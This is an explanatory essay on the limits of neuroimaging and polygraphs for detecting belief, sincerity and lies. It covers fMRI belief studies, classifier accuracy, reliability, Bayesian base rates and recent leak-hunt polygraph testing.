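Researchers usually read a rise in the BOLD signal as more neural activity and a fall as less. Epp and colleagues tested this by comparing the signal with oxygen consumption, a more direct sign of neural activity. In about 40 percent of the voxels with a significant BOLD response, oxygen use had changed in the opposite direction. The mismatch affected 31 percent of the voxels where the signal rose and 66 percent of those where it fell.

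Their explanation is that a brain region can meet extra demand for oxygen by drawing in more blood, as in the standard account, or by taking a larger share of the oxygen from the blood already passing through. In the second case, deoxygenated hemoglobin builds up and the BOLD signal falls even though the neurons are using more oxygen. In one example calculated with a standard model, oxygen use rises by 23 percent, blood flow rises by only about 5 percent, and the signal drops by 1.3 percent.

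The 40 percent figure is probably too high. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (2026) reanalyzes the same data and finds that the oxygen estimates varied greatly from person to person. In 77.2 percent of the responding voxels, the group showed no statistically significant change in oxygen use, so it was impossible to tell whether oxygen use agreed with the BOLD signal. Among voxels where the signal rose, 26 percent showed a significant oxygen change in the same direction and only 0.4 percent in the opposite direction. Among voxels where it fell, 1.7 percent showed a significant change in the same direction and 14.6 percent in the opposite direction.

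One of the paper's reviewers warned against reading too much into the 77.2 percent, because a nonsignificant result might mean either that oxygen use didn't change or that the study had too little data to detect a change. Still, in both analyses a fall in the BOLD signal was harder to interpret than a rise. This matters for studies of belief because their best-replicated finding involves a fall.

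Blood flow can also change with a person's alertness. The Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026) describes a mouse study which proposed that blood flow reflects the interplay of two groups of brain cells. Landemard told The Transmitter that the blood signal "reflects more than just bulk firing rate", and another researcher, Drew, said that people who study these fluctuations need to take arousal into account. A university student judging statements for course credit is probably more relaxed than an applicant whose scan may decide whether he goes to war.

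A belief detector could work without its builders knowing what the neurons are doing, as long as the signal differs consistently between belief and disbelief. Someone would have to test whether that difference stays the same in people with different blood vessels and levels of anxiety.

### The first belief experiments

Early brain imaging of religion mostly studied practices. According to the review *Believing and Beliefs* (2022), the first study of how the brain processes a religious belief came from Azari and colleagues, who scanned Protestants as they recited Psalm 23. Compared with reciting a nursery rhyme, reciting the psalm produced the strongest response in the upper part of the frontal lobe, near the midline. But an atheist can also recite a psalm, so reciting one is not by itself evidence of belief.

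In *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty* (2007), Harris, Sheth and Cohen scanned 14 adults as they pressed a button to judge statements true, false or undecidable. The statements covered mathematics, geography, word meanings, general facts, religion, ethics and the participants' own lives. One mathematical item, reprinted in Scientific American's *Adam's Maxim and Spinoza's Conjecture*, was "(2 + 6) + 8 = 16." The researchers included many topics because they were looking for a response to belief regardless of its subject.

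Harris and his coauthors found more signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the midline at the front of the brain, when people judged statements true than when they judged them false. Rejected statements produced more signal in several other regions, including the anterior insula, which other researchers had linked to pain and disgust. They suggested that accepting or rejecting a statement relies on fairly primitive processing of pleasure and displeasure, and that false statements "might actually disgust us." *Different areas of the brain respond to belief, uncertainty*, a UCLA Health press release, described a future in which imaging could tell these states apart in real time, and mentioned detecting deception.

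The 2009 study was a better test of whether the response depends on the subject matter. Harris and colleagues compared 15 committed Christians with 15 nonbelievers, and wrote the statements in sets of four:

- The Biblical God really exists.
- The Biblical God is a myth.
- Santa Claus is a myth.
- Santa Claus really exists.

The two groups should agree with each other about Santa Claus and disagree about God. One group therefore often accepted statements that the other rejected, so the wording could hardly explain a difference between "true" and "false". The ventromedial region again showed more signal for "true" in both groups, for both religious and nonreligious statements. This is good evidence that, on average, the region responds differently when people accept a statement than when they reject it.

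To get clear cases, the researchers tested the statements online, where about 5,000 people rated each one, and kept only those that reliably drew the strongest possible agreement or disagreement. They chose the participants by telephone interview. Even so, they had to drop seven of the 40 people they scanned because their answers did not fit their group, Christian or nonbeliever. For these seven, between 22 and 43 percent of the answers in a category were the wrong ones for their group. One person who had passed the interview as a nonbeliever agreed with 43 percent of the Christian statements in the scanner.

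Harris and colleagues planned this exclusion in advance and never analyzed the seven scans, so they weren't picking convenient results. They blamed the short interview, and said they wanted to study belief and disbelief "in their purest form." That was reasonable for their purpose, but a draft board would have little use for a scanner that worked only on people whose convictions were already obvious. It would want to know about people like the nonbeliever who accepted 43 percent of Christian doctrine, and the study provides no evidence about them.

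The paper ends by listing possible applications, among them "the use of 'belief-detection' as a surrogate for 'lie-detection.'" This would avoid relying on signs of lying, such as fear. If an applicant said that all killing is wrong and his brain responded as it does to statements he rejects, the board would catch him even if he was calm. The experiment did not test this. Nobody had a reason to lie, and after the scan the participants reviewed their answers to confirm that they had meant them, so anyone who pressed "true" presumably also believed the statement. No one pressed "true" while privately thinking "false", as an insincere applicant would. The study therefore cannot show whether the signal would match such an applicant's answer or his belief.

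### Separating belief from certainty

Another problem with the first study is that it didn't ask people how sure they were when they answered "true" or "false", although they could answer "undecidable". If they felt surer of the statements they accepted than of those they rejected, a brain region that responded only to certainty would have looked like one that responded to belief.

In *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, Howlett and Paulus (2015) had 14 adults rate propositions as true or false and then rate how certain they were. They also compared propositions that evidence could settle with ones that it couldn't, and found differences in two brain regions, one on the upper side of the frontal lobe and the other on the midline toward the back of the brain. A detector calibrated on facts about geography may therefore not work on moral convictions.

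*The truth is in there* (Gerchen, Glock and colleagues, 2024) used the two-question method with 30 people and statements about facts, politics, religion, conspiracy theories and superstition. *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* (Bruns, Scholz and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, used it with 27 people and much simpler statements. Each statement applied an adjective to the participant, a close friend or relative, or the former German chancellor Angela Merkel, as in "I am lazy" or "Merkel is lazy". Participants answered yes or no, then used a slider to rate their certainty from 0 to 100 percent.

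The worry about certainty was justified, because certainty did differ between belief and disbelief. In the study by Bruns and colleagues, people were on average 75 percent certain about the statements they judged true and 70 percent certain about those they judged false. In the earlier study by Gerchen and colleagues, people were more certain about the statements they judged false, perhaps because people reject superstitions and conspiracy theories forcefully. Yet in both studies the ventromedial region showed more signal for belief than for disbelief. If the region responded only to certainty, the effect should have reversed along with the certainty ratings. So the original finding held up, and it probably doesn't just reflect how sure people felt.

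Uncertainty affected a different region, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is higher on the midline. Gerchen and colleagues concluded that the brain handles belief along two separate dimensions, one from false to true and the other from uncertain to certain. Bruns and colleagues also found the uncertainty effect, in an overlapping region. The effect appeared again in *Neural Convergence of Graded Belief and Binary Belief Uncertainty*, in which 29 people rated how strongly they believed 16 conspiracy claims.

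This second region responds to uncertainty about many things, which limits its use to a board that has to decide whether a conviction is "deeply held". Neuroscience News describes an experiment in which Berkay and colleagues scanned 46 people while they made guesses about other people's minds, human bodies and physical objects. Uncertainty explained the response, whether or not the guess concerned a mind. A strong signal could also indicate the opposite of doubt. Bruns and colleagues mention a study by Kaplan and colleagues that challenged people's political views and found that those with more activity in this region changed their minds less. An applicant whose dorsomedial cortex responded strongly to "killing is always wrong" might be doubting the claim, holding to it firmly, or trying to work out what "always" covers.

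Results for disbelief are much less consistent than those for belief. The first study linked disbelief to the anterior insula, among other places. In 2009, Harris and colleagues linked it to the insula only after relaxing their statistical threshold, and they could not readily explain the regions that passed the normal one. Gerchen and colleagues found a cluster near the front of the temporal lobe that extended into the amygdala. Bruns and colleagues found no disbelief region while people were reading. They found one when people answered, but it looked so much like the uncertainty effect that it may have been the same thing. Small samples and different statements could account for some of this inconsistency, but a detector's designer still has no agreed sign that someone thinks a statement is false.

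### What else the belief region responds to

Activity in the ventromedial region also changes when people think about themselves, receive rewards, or judge how much something is worth. Harris and colleagues thought the effect they had found might reflect the greater personal relevance or reward value of true statements. They also acknowledged that activity in a region can reliably indicate a mental state only if the region responds to that state alone, and that very few regions do.

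Bruns and colleagues designed their study to look at how belief overlaps with thinking about oneself. Comparing statements about the participant with statements about other people gave a cluster of 3,523 voxels, which included the ventromedial region and a large area around it. Comparing belief with disbelief gave a cluster of 224 voxels, which only partly overlapped the first, at the edges. The researchers concluded that believing something and thinking about oneself are distinct processes in the brain. But when they tested each kind of statement separately, the belief effect was significant only for statements about the self. With only 27 participants, they may have missed weaker effects for statements about friends and Merkel.

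The two processes would be hard to separate in a conscientious objector. "I could never kill another person" is a statement about himself that he hopes he believes and very much wants others to think he believes. Bruns and colleagues did not record whether their adjectives were flattering, so they could not rule out that people's liking for good news about themselves had contributed to the signal.

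The 2009 study also found that a part of the ventromedial cortex near the belief area showed more signal for nonreligious statements than for religious ones, whether or not people accepted them. A technician might set a cutoff for belief halfway between a man's responses to "eagles really exist" and "Santa Claus really exists". If his response to all religious statements was somewhat lower, his sincere belief in God might be classed as disbelief.

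Some brain responses depended on a statement's content and hardly at all on who believed it. Christians rejecting "The Biblical God is a myth" and nonbelievers affirming it showed increased signal in the same areas, including the ventral striatum, a deep brain structure that researchers associate with reward. Harris and colleagues suggested that both groups enjoyed giving their answer. An examiner who saw this response could tell that the statement mattered to the person, but not whether the person believed it. PsyPost reports a more encouraging result, in which people with strong and weak belief in conspiracy theories showed different patterns of activity, though only when judging statements about conspiracies.

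The ventromedial region is very active when people are resting and quiets down when they start most tasks. In both Harris studies and both studies from the German laboratory, its signal dropped below the resting level, and it dropped further for statements that people rejected. The phrase "more signal for belief" is therefore a little misleading, because it describes a smaller drop. Both Epp and colleagues and their critics found drops in signal hard to connect to what neurons are doing, and Epp and colleagues found a similar rate of mismatch in the network of resting-state regions as elsewhere.

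It is unclear what the region contributes. Bruns and colleagues discuss a theory that it attaches a kind of "false" tag to doubtful ideas, which would mean it deals with doubt more than belief. Asp and colleagues offer some support, having found that people with damage to the region were more easily taken in by misleading advertising. This suggests that the region affects what people accept and isn't just active at the same time, as the signal for wing position was in Dennett's locusts. But a region can help people reject misleading advertisements without holding a readable record of which statements they believe.

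### Predicting single answers

These results are all averages over many statements and people. A detector would have to work on one person at a time, and preferably on one statement. Douglas and colleagues tried to do this by training software to use the recording made while a participant read and judged a statement to predict whether they had answered "true" or "false".

Douglas and colleagues began with fMRI recordings from 14 people who had judged statements like those in the first Harris study. Independent component analysis separated each person's recording into patterns of activity that rise and fall together across the brain, much as one might separate the voices in a recording of a crowded room. Software then learned how strongly each pattern was present when the person accepted or rejected a statement. In their first paper, from 2011, they compared six learning algorithms, the best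 of which classified 92 percent of the answers correctly. They found that about six patterns were enough, and that accuracy held up in a later scanning session with the same people.

The 2013 paper reports accuracies of 80 to 91 percent for fMRI, depending on the algorithm. For EEG, the researchers recruited 23 new people, but the main analysis excluded ten who saw the statements one word at a time. For the other 13, the software was right 86 to 93 percent of the time. With gamma waves alone, the most informative single frequency band, its accuracy was about 79 percent. Someone who always guessed "false" would have scored about 54 percent, since the EEG participants accepted 45.6 percent of the statements.

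These impressive figures show that a single brain response can carry a lot of information about the answer a person is giving, but the software had already learned from that person's other answers. Each participant judged about 180 statements in a session. The researchers divided one person's trials at random into ten groups, trained the software on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test. The software therefore had some 160 of the person's own answers to learn from before each test. The researchers did not train the software on some people and test it on others, so these studies don't show how well it would do with someone new.

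Douglas and colleagues mixed statements on all topics together, so when the software predicted a person's answer about ethics, it had usually been trained on that person's answers to other ethical statements. A board could imitate the procedure by first asking an applicant 160 harmless questions, but the software would then have to learn from answers about eagles and arithmetic and classify an answer about killing. The studies did not include this harder test.

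Software can also reach high accuracy without detecting belief. People answer "true" faster than "false", by a quarter of a second on average in the 2009 study. In the EEG data, the moment that best distinguished belief came more than half a second earlier than the one for disbelief. Software that had only learned to recognize quick decisions would therefore do fairly well. The random division of trials may also have raised the fMRI accuracy. Blood oxygen changes so slowly that the responses to neighboring statements overlap, and the researchers had kept only trials that came in runs of the same answer. A test trial could then share some of its signal with a training trial that had the same label. Accuracy was similar in a later session, which eases this concern somewhat, but holding back whole stretches of the recording for testing would be better.

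### Would the same person get the same result twice?

The size of a person's overall brain response, rather than their response to single statements, could be used to measure how strongly they believe only if it were reliable.

Elliott and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, collected 90 experiments in which a total of 1,008 people had done a task in a scanner more than once. They calculated each experiment's reliability on a scale from 0, where a second scan ranks people in an order unrelated to the first, to 1, where it reproduces their scores exactly. The average was 0.397. In two further sets of data, covering 11 widely used tasks, reliability in the brain regions of interest ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. Scans of children are less reliable. Kennedy and colleagues (2022) found average values below 0.1 in a large American study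 of child development, partly because children move their heads.

A measure with low reliability can still produce a solid group result. If nearly everyone shows a slightly smaller fall for statements they believe, the average difference will appear in study after study, as the ventromedial effect has. But when people differ little from one another, most of the difference between any two of them on a given day is noise, so a board could learn almost nothing from it about which applicant has the stronger conviction.

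Reliability also limits how well a measure can agree with anything else. Think of a person's score X as a stable part T plus a random error E that is different each time. The reliability of X is the stable share of its variance, meaning the variance of T divided by the variance of X. Only the stable part can be related to a trait such as strength of conviction, since the error is random. The error still adds to the spread of the scores, and this dilutes the correlation. If the trait also has to be measured imperfectly, the same thing happens on that side, and the full formula is

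observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

where Y is the measure of the trait. Take the best possible case, in which the stable part of the brain response corresponds perfectly to conviction and an infallible judge has scored everyone's conviction without error. With a reliability of 0.4 for the scan, the correlation would be √0.4, or about 0.63. The scan would then account for 40 percent of the variation in conviction. If the true correlation were a more plausible 0.5, the observed one would be about 0.32, and the scan would account for 10 percent.

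Averaging several scans helps because random errors partly cancel out. If one scan has reliability r, the average of k scans has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Four scans at 0.4 each would give 1.6 / 2.2, or about 0.73, and raise the maximum possible correlation from 0.63 to 0.85. The formula assumes that the person doesn't change between scans. A man who reads "all killing is wrong" for the fourth time in a month may be bored by it, so his response may have changed even though his belief has not.

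Kragel and colleagues (2021) replied to Elliott and colleagues that most of the poor reliability figures came from averaging the activity in a single region, and that patterns spread over many voxels can be much more reliable. That would favor software like that of Douglas and colleagues. Their software also compares a person's responses with each other rather than with other people's, so 0.4 doesn't apply to it directly. None of this work measured the reliability of the ventromedial belief effect itself. Bruns and colleagues scanned each participant in a single session, and Harris and colleagues (2009) gave no retest figures, so 0.4 is a guess based on other tasks.

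## From a signal to a verdict about one person

Even if a brain scan gave an applicant the same score every time, a draft board would still have to work out what the score implied about him. In the belief-scanning experiments, researchers assumed people answered honestly and looked at the brain responses that went with their answers. A board would have to infer the belief from the brain response. The chance that a believer produces a certain response can be very different from the chance that someone who produces it is a believer.

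### Bayes' rule

Poldrack illustrates the difference with a weather example in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days, is cloudy on 30 percent, and never rains without clouds. If it is raining, the chance of clouds is 100 percent. If it is cloudy, the chance of rain is only 67 percent (20/30).

Bayes' rule is the general formula for getting from one of these probabilities to the other:

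P(B | s) = P(s | B) × P(B) / [P(s | B) × P(B) + P(s | not B) × P(not B)]

Here B means that a person is in the mental state at issue, s means that the signal appears, and P(B) is the probability of the state before anyone looks at the signal. The numerator covers people who are in the state and give the signal, and the denominator covers everyone who gives the signal for any reason. The probability that a person with the signal is in the state is therefore the share of people with the signal who are in the state.

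The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × P(s | B) / P(s | not B)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a signal appears in 90 percent of people who are in the state and 30 percent of people who aren't, the ratio is 3, and seeing the signal triples the odds that a person is in the state. If it appears in 90 percent of both groups, the ratio is 1, and seeing the signal doesn't change the odds, even though nearly everyone in the state produces it.

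### Language and Broca's area

Poldrack examines reverse inference, which is reasoning from observed brain activity back to the mental process that supposedly caused it. One team found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". That would follow if the striatum responded only to reward, but otherwise something else about suckling could have caused the extra activity.

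Poldrack tested a famous reverse inference to find out how much evidence a typical one provides. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, has long been associated with language, so researchers who see activity there may infer that a person is processing language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers for activity within a cube 20 millimeters wide in that part of the brain.

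Activity in the cube was found in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19 percent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5 percent). The ratio of these two percentages, called the likelihood ratio, is about 2.3. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a task involved language should therefore raise that to 69 percent after seeing the activity, while someone who started at 10 percent should raise it to only about 20 percent. By a common convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

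The ratio was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimeters wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimeters wide. Broca's area, as researchers often define it, has about the volume of a 28-millimeter cube, so many inferences about it are probably weak.

These figures are rough because they count published comparisons, and researchers don't study or publish everything equally often. The database's categories were also crude. Those under cognition included language, music and reasoning but not belief, so Poldrack could not have made the same calculation for belief and the ventromedial region.

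Poldrack suggests two ways to strengthen a reverse inference. Researchers can look for a more selective response, perhaps in a network of regions instead of one, or they can gather other evidence, such as how people behave, that makes the conclusion more probable before the scan. For a draft board, the other evidence would be the applicant's letters, his past conduct and the people who vouch for him. If the scan's likelihood ratio were about 2, the verdict would still depend mostly on this other evidence.

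### What else produces the signal of lying

The strength of a reverse inference depends heavily on how often the signal appears for other reasons. A *confound* is something that tends to accompany the state of interest and also affects the signal, so an examiner can mistake it for that state. Each of the main lie detection methods has its own confound.

A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure, heart rate and usually sweating. In one common format, the examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about the matter under investigation, such as whether they gave classified documents to a reporter, with their reactions to vaguer questions about past dishonesty. The theory is that guilty people react more to the first kind and innocent people to the second. But an innocent person may also react more to the first kind, because they can see which question could end their career. The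 polygraph records arousal, which can come from lying, fear of being wrongly accused, or anger at the question.

This criticism is old. *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2003 report in which the US National Research Council observed that scientists were still raising many of the objections critics had made to psychologist William Marston's 1917 blood-pressure test.

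Brain scanning seemed to offer a way to detect lies without relying on arousal. Farah and colleagues (2014) explain in *Functional MRI-based lie detection* that it appealed because it measured the thinking involved in deception and so might detect deception itself. A liar has to hold back the true answer, produce another and keep the story consistent, which takes effort and creates conflict between two possible responses. Setionago (2026) describes in *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing* an experiment in which merely anticipating a lie produced signs of mental effort.

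Feng, Hung and Hsieh, in *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain*, point out that lying was harder than telling the truth in most earlier experiments, so software that appeared to detect deception may have detected the extra effort instead. They designed tasks in which the two were equally hard. At a conscientious objector's hearing, the difficulty would not be matched. An honest applicant may struggle to say whether he would use force against a robber, while a dishonest one may have practiced his answer until it comes easily.

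Langleben (2008), an early contributor to fMRI lie detection, stressed that the method detects only differences between two brain states. Researchers had used it to distinguish lying from truth-telling or another comparison state, not to identify deception on its own. The meaning of a difference therefore depends on the comparison. If a technician compares a man's answer about killing with his answer about his date of birth, the two will differ in many ways besides honesty.

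EEG memory tests are designed to detect recognition rather than lying. An examiner shows a suspect a series of objects, including one that only the culprit should recognize, such as the murder weapon. A person's EEG tends to show a rise in voltage, called the P300, roughly a third of a second or more after they see something rare and meaningful to them. *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading* (Rissman and Murphy, 2024) reviews EEG and fMRI research of this kind.

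An innocent person would also recognize the weapon if they had witnessed the crime or had seen the weapon in a newspaper or during an earlier interrogation. The method depends on a piece of knowledge that only guilty people have. It is hard to think of knowledge that only sincere pacifists have, since an impostor can learn the creed too.

### Telling lies from selfishness

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of a confound directly. They scanned 40 young adults in Beijing while they played a game with money. On each trial, the participant saw two ways of dividing the money, such as $10 for themselves and $7 for another player, or the reverse. The participant then sent a message to the other player, who would choose an option without seeing the amounts. In the deception task, the message had to be either "Option A will earn you more money than B" or the opposite, so sending the selfish message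 meant lying. The researchers told participants that receivers usually followed the message, and real payments depended on the choices.

The control task had the same players and payoffs, but the messages were statements like "I prefer that you choose option A", so a participant could be just as selfish without lying. Participants recommended the selfish option less often when it required a lie (54.6 percent of the time) than when it didn't (61.9 percent).

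The researchers dropped seven participants who had made nearly all their choices the same way, leaving 33. They trained software on 32 people's brain responses in the deception task, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this for everyone. Given one average brain image from a person's lies and one from the same person's truths, the software identified which was which 78.8 percent of the time.

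The researchers then gave the same software images from the control task, where nobody had lied. It distinguished selfish choices from generous ones 69.7 percent of the time, which was not significantly worse than its earlier 78.8 percent. When they tested whether it could tell lies from selfish choices that involved no lie, it did no better than chance. The 78.8 percent result alone would have made it look like a fairly good lie detector.

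Even that figure would not apply to an interrogation. To make an average image of someone's lies, the researchers had to know which answers were lies. An examiner wants to know about a single answer, and on single trials the software's area under the curve (AUC) was 56.6 percent. This means that, given one lie and one truth picked at random, it had a 56.6 percent chance of scoring the lie higher, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

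Lee and colleagues tried four ways of removing the confound. Deleting the brain areas that responded to selfishness didn't work well, because those areas also carried information about lying. Adding the control trials to the training data as examples of truth-telling, or statistically subtracting the control choices, reduced the confound only by making the software worse at detecting lies.

Their own method, which they call dual-goal tuning, worked better. The software's prediction is a weighted sum of activity across the brain, so its knowledge amounts to a list of weights, b, with one for each voxel. From the control task, the researchers calculated another list, c, which records how strongly each voxel's activity goes up or down with selfish choices. If b and c point in similar directions, the software will respond to selfishness. The method therefore removes some or all of the part of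 b that lies along c:

new b = b − g × [(c · b) / (c · c)] × c

Each dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The number g sets how much to remove. The researchers chose it so that the software would do no better than chance on the control task. With g = 1, the new weights are at right angles to c.

After this correction, the software's scores were almost unrelated to selfishness in the control task, while its AUC for single lies fell only slightly, to 56.0 percent. It could also now distinguish lies from selfish choices, which none of the other methods could do. Activity in part of the visual cortex no longer predicted lies, presumably because it had reflected something common to both tasks, but activity in the superior frontal gyrus, on the upper part of the frontal lobe, still did.

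The correction is an advance because it shows that researchers can sometimes separate a confound from the signal even when both come from the same brain regions. But the AUC for telling lies from selfish choices was 53.3 percent, hardly better than guessing. The method also removes only confounds that the control task contains. Lee and colleagues note that the remaining signal could come from other processes, such as the effort of checking whether a message is true, and that participants could lie only in the ways the game allowed.

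To correct a sincerity detector in the same way, researchers would need a control task that matched an insincere hearing in everything except the insincerity. The applicant's hope of avoiding the army, his nervousness and his rehearsed answers would all have to be the same. A sincere applicant comes close, but researchers could use him as a control only if they already knew he was sincere.

### Feeling of memory and fact of memory

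A signal can also follow a person's own view more closely than the facts. In *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010) showed 16 people a large set of faces to study. About an hour later, they scanned the participants while showing them 400 faces, some already studied and some new. For each face, participants chose one of five answers, ranging from remembering the moment they had studied it to high confidence that it was new.

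Participants correctly judged whether they had studied a face about 71 percent of the time. When they were wrong, a new face felt familiar or a studied face felt new. These mistakes let Rissman and colleagues separate how a face felt from whether the person had actually seen it.

When participants answered correctly, so that feeling and fact agreed, the software could tell old faces from new ones with an AUC of 0.83. Among faces that participants had really studied, it could tell which ones had felt old with an AUC of 0.75. Among new faces, the AUC was 0.70. But when the researchers held the feeling constant, the software did poorly at telling which faces participants had really seen. Its AUC was 0.59 for faces they had called old with low confidence, and 0.51, no better than chance, for faces they had called new with low confidence.

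This is a serious problem for a criminal court, because a sincere but mistaken witness could look much like an accurate one. It matters less to a draft board, which would be well served by a measure that tracks sincere belief, whether or not the belief is true.

Encouragingly, the software did about as well when the researchers trained it only on other people's brain data, so the signs of remembering a face seem to be fairly similar from one person to the next. Douglas and colleagues did not try this with belief.

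A second experiment was less promising. Seven new participants first judged whether each face was male or female, which did not require them to think about whether they had seen it before. On that task, the AUC for telling previously seen faces from new ones was 0.56, not clearly different from chance. It rose to 0.71 when the same people had to judge whether they had seen each face before. Memory could be detected from the scans when people were trying to remember and reporting the result honestly. An applicant who wanted to hide his view of war would have a reason not to think about it in the scanner, and it is unclear what the software would then detect.

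### Group averages and single people

A researcher can be almost certain that two groups differ and still be unable to tell which group a given person belongs to. For example, sincere applicants might average 52 points on a brain measure and insincere ones 50, with scores in each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. In a study of 1,000 people from each group, the difference between the averages would be more than four times its standard error (the typical amount it varies by chance), which is highly statistically significant. But if equal numbers of sincere and insincere applicants came before a board that exempted everyone scoring above 51, its decisions would be right only 54 percent of the time.

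The two curves overlap almost completely. When they have the same shape and the groups are the same size, the best possible share of correct verdicts is

Φ(d / 2)

where d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its middle. In this example, d is 0.2. If d were 1, which psychologists would consider a large effect, 69 percent of the verdicts would be correct. For 95 percent, d would have to be about 3.3. Testing more people makes the estimate of d more precise, but it does not make d larger.

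Lee and colleagues' software, for example, achieved an AUC of 56.6 percent on single trials. If its scores followed bell curves, that would correspond to a d of about 0.24 and to correct verdicts about 55 percent of the time. The probability of getting such a good result by chance was only 0.4 percent, so the software almost certainly detected something, but not enough to judge a single answer.

An average can also hide people who respond in the opposite way. If 70 percent of people show a stronger signal when they lie and the other 30 percent show a weaker one, the group average may still show a clear increase. A board that applied the group's rule to someone in the minority would get the wrong answer, and repeating the scan would only make the board more confident in it. Calibrating the test on each person could fix this, but the examiner would need examples of that person lying and telling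 the truth about comparable things.

In *Castles in the Sky?* (2026), Rustad and Brennen reviewed about 20 years of research on fMRI lie detection and considered whether courts could use the method to decide if a specific person had told a specific lie. They concluded that it is not suitable as a lie detector because of the difficulty of applying group findings to individuals, its current accuracy, doubts about its reliability and the ease with which an uncooperative person can disrupt it. Farah and colleagues had written in 2014 that no method of lie detection had proved highly accurate, so the outlook for forensic use had not improved much in 12 years.

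### When most people are telling the truth

A test that classified people well in a balanced experiment could still produce mostly false accusations if few of the people who took it were lying. The National Research Council's report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), explained this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed that the polygraph had an AUC of 0.90, slightly better than the typical result in the studies it had reviewed. Examiners can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing, and the council worked out the results for two choices:

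| Where examiners set the cutoff | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| To spare most innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the first cutoff, 1,606 people would fail, and about one in 200 of them would be a spy. The agency would have to investigate nearly a sixth of its staff and would still miss two spies. With the second, it would investigate only 41 people, but eight of the ten spies would pass. Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it when screening employees.

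Spies are extremely rare, but the problem also arises when the condition is more common. Imagine that 1,000 people claim to be conscientious objectors, and 950 of them are sincere. A test for insincerity correctly classifies 90 percent of each group. It flags 45 of the 50 insincere claimants and 95 of the 950 sincere ones, so 95 of the 140 people it flags, or 68 percent, are sincere.

The odds version of Bayes' rule gives the same result. Before the test, the odds that a claimant is insincere are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, so the odds after a flag are 9 to 19, a probability of 32 percent. A board that described the test as "90 percent accurate" might think a flagged claimant was 90 percent likely to be insincere. That would require a likelihood ratio of 171, which means that a test that still caught 90 percent of insincere claimants could flag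 no more than about one sincere claimant in 190.

If the board rejected everyone the test flagged and believed everyone else, it would make 100 mistakes, 95 about sincere people and 5 about insincere ones. If it ignored the test and believed every claimant, it would make 50. Using a test that is right 90 percent of the time would therefore double the number of wrong decisions. The board might still prefer to use the test if it thought that exempting an insincere man was much worse than drafting a sincere pacifist, but someone would have to defend that judgment.

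The same test looks more useful as a first screen. It clears 860 people, of whom 855, or 99.4 percent, are sincere. The board could exempt them without a hearing and spend its time looking further into the 140 people flagged. Doctors often use cheap screening tests this way before ordering a better one. Screening works only if a better test exists, though, and for sincerity the next step would be the old hearing, with an officer who already knew that the applicant had failed a brain scan.

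Repeating the test helps only to the extent that its errors are random. If they were all random, a second test of the 140 flagged people would flag about 40 of the insincere claimants and 10 of the sincere ones, so 81 percent of those who failed twice would be insincere. But many errors are not random. A sincere man who fails because he is terrified of the board will probably be terrified the second time as well.

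### Polygraphs and leak hunts since 2025

US agencies have used polygraphs for decades to screen people with access to secrets. Since 2025, they have also used them widely to find out who has been talking to reporters. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025), the FBI began giving its employees polygraphs over leaks in April 2025. A spokesperson said the leaks involved potential damage to security protocols.

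Some questions went beyond leaks. Marcus, in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, relays a New York Times report that examiners had asked one senior employee whether they had said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash Patel. Knowing whether someone made such a remark does not settle whether they are loyal, because a loyal employee may complain about a boss and a disloyal one may keep quiet. An examiner who uses the polygraph this way has to infer a remark from a physical reaction, then disloyalty from the remark, and either inference may be wrong.

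The dispute over who ordered the tests continued into 2026. In May, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FBI Director Kash Patel targets press* (2026), the news outlet MS NOW reported that Patel had told more than two dozen employees, including people on his security detail, to take polygraphs. Patel denied it in the Senate, saying, "I don't order any polygraph tests," but people familiar with the tests told The New York Times that he had ordered them.

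After details of US weapons stockpiles appeared in the press, about 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff had to take polygraphs, according to a New York Times report described in The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026). Analysts and officials said polygraphs on this scale were rare, if not unprecedented, in a leak investigation. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) cited two sources who said nobody had failed the questions about leaking to the media.

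The National Research Council's figures allow a rough estimate of how much that result shows. Suppose 50 innocent people took a polygraph with the cutoff that catches most spies. Each would have a 16 percent chance of failing, so about eight would probably fail, and the chance of everyone passing would be about 1 in 6,000. With the more lenient cutoff, all 50 would pass about 80 percent of the time, but a leaker would also pass 80 percent of the time. If investigators had thought it equally likely that the group contained one leaker or none, a clean result on the lenient test would reduce the probability of a leaker only from 50 to about 44 percent. The real examiners may have used another cutoff, and nobody knows how accurate their test was, but if every innocent person in a large group can pass a polygraph, a leaker probably can too.

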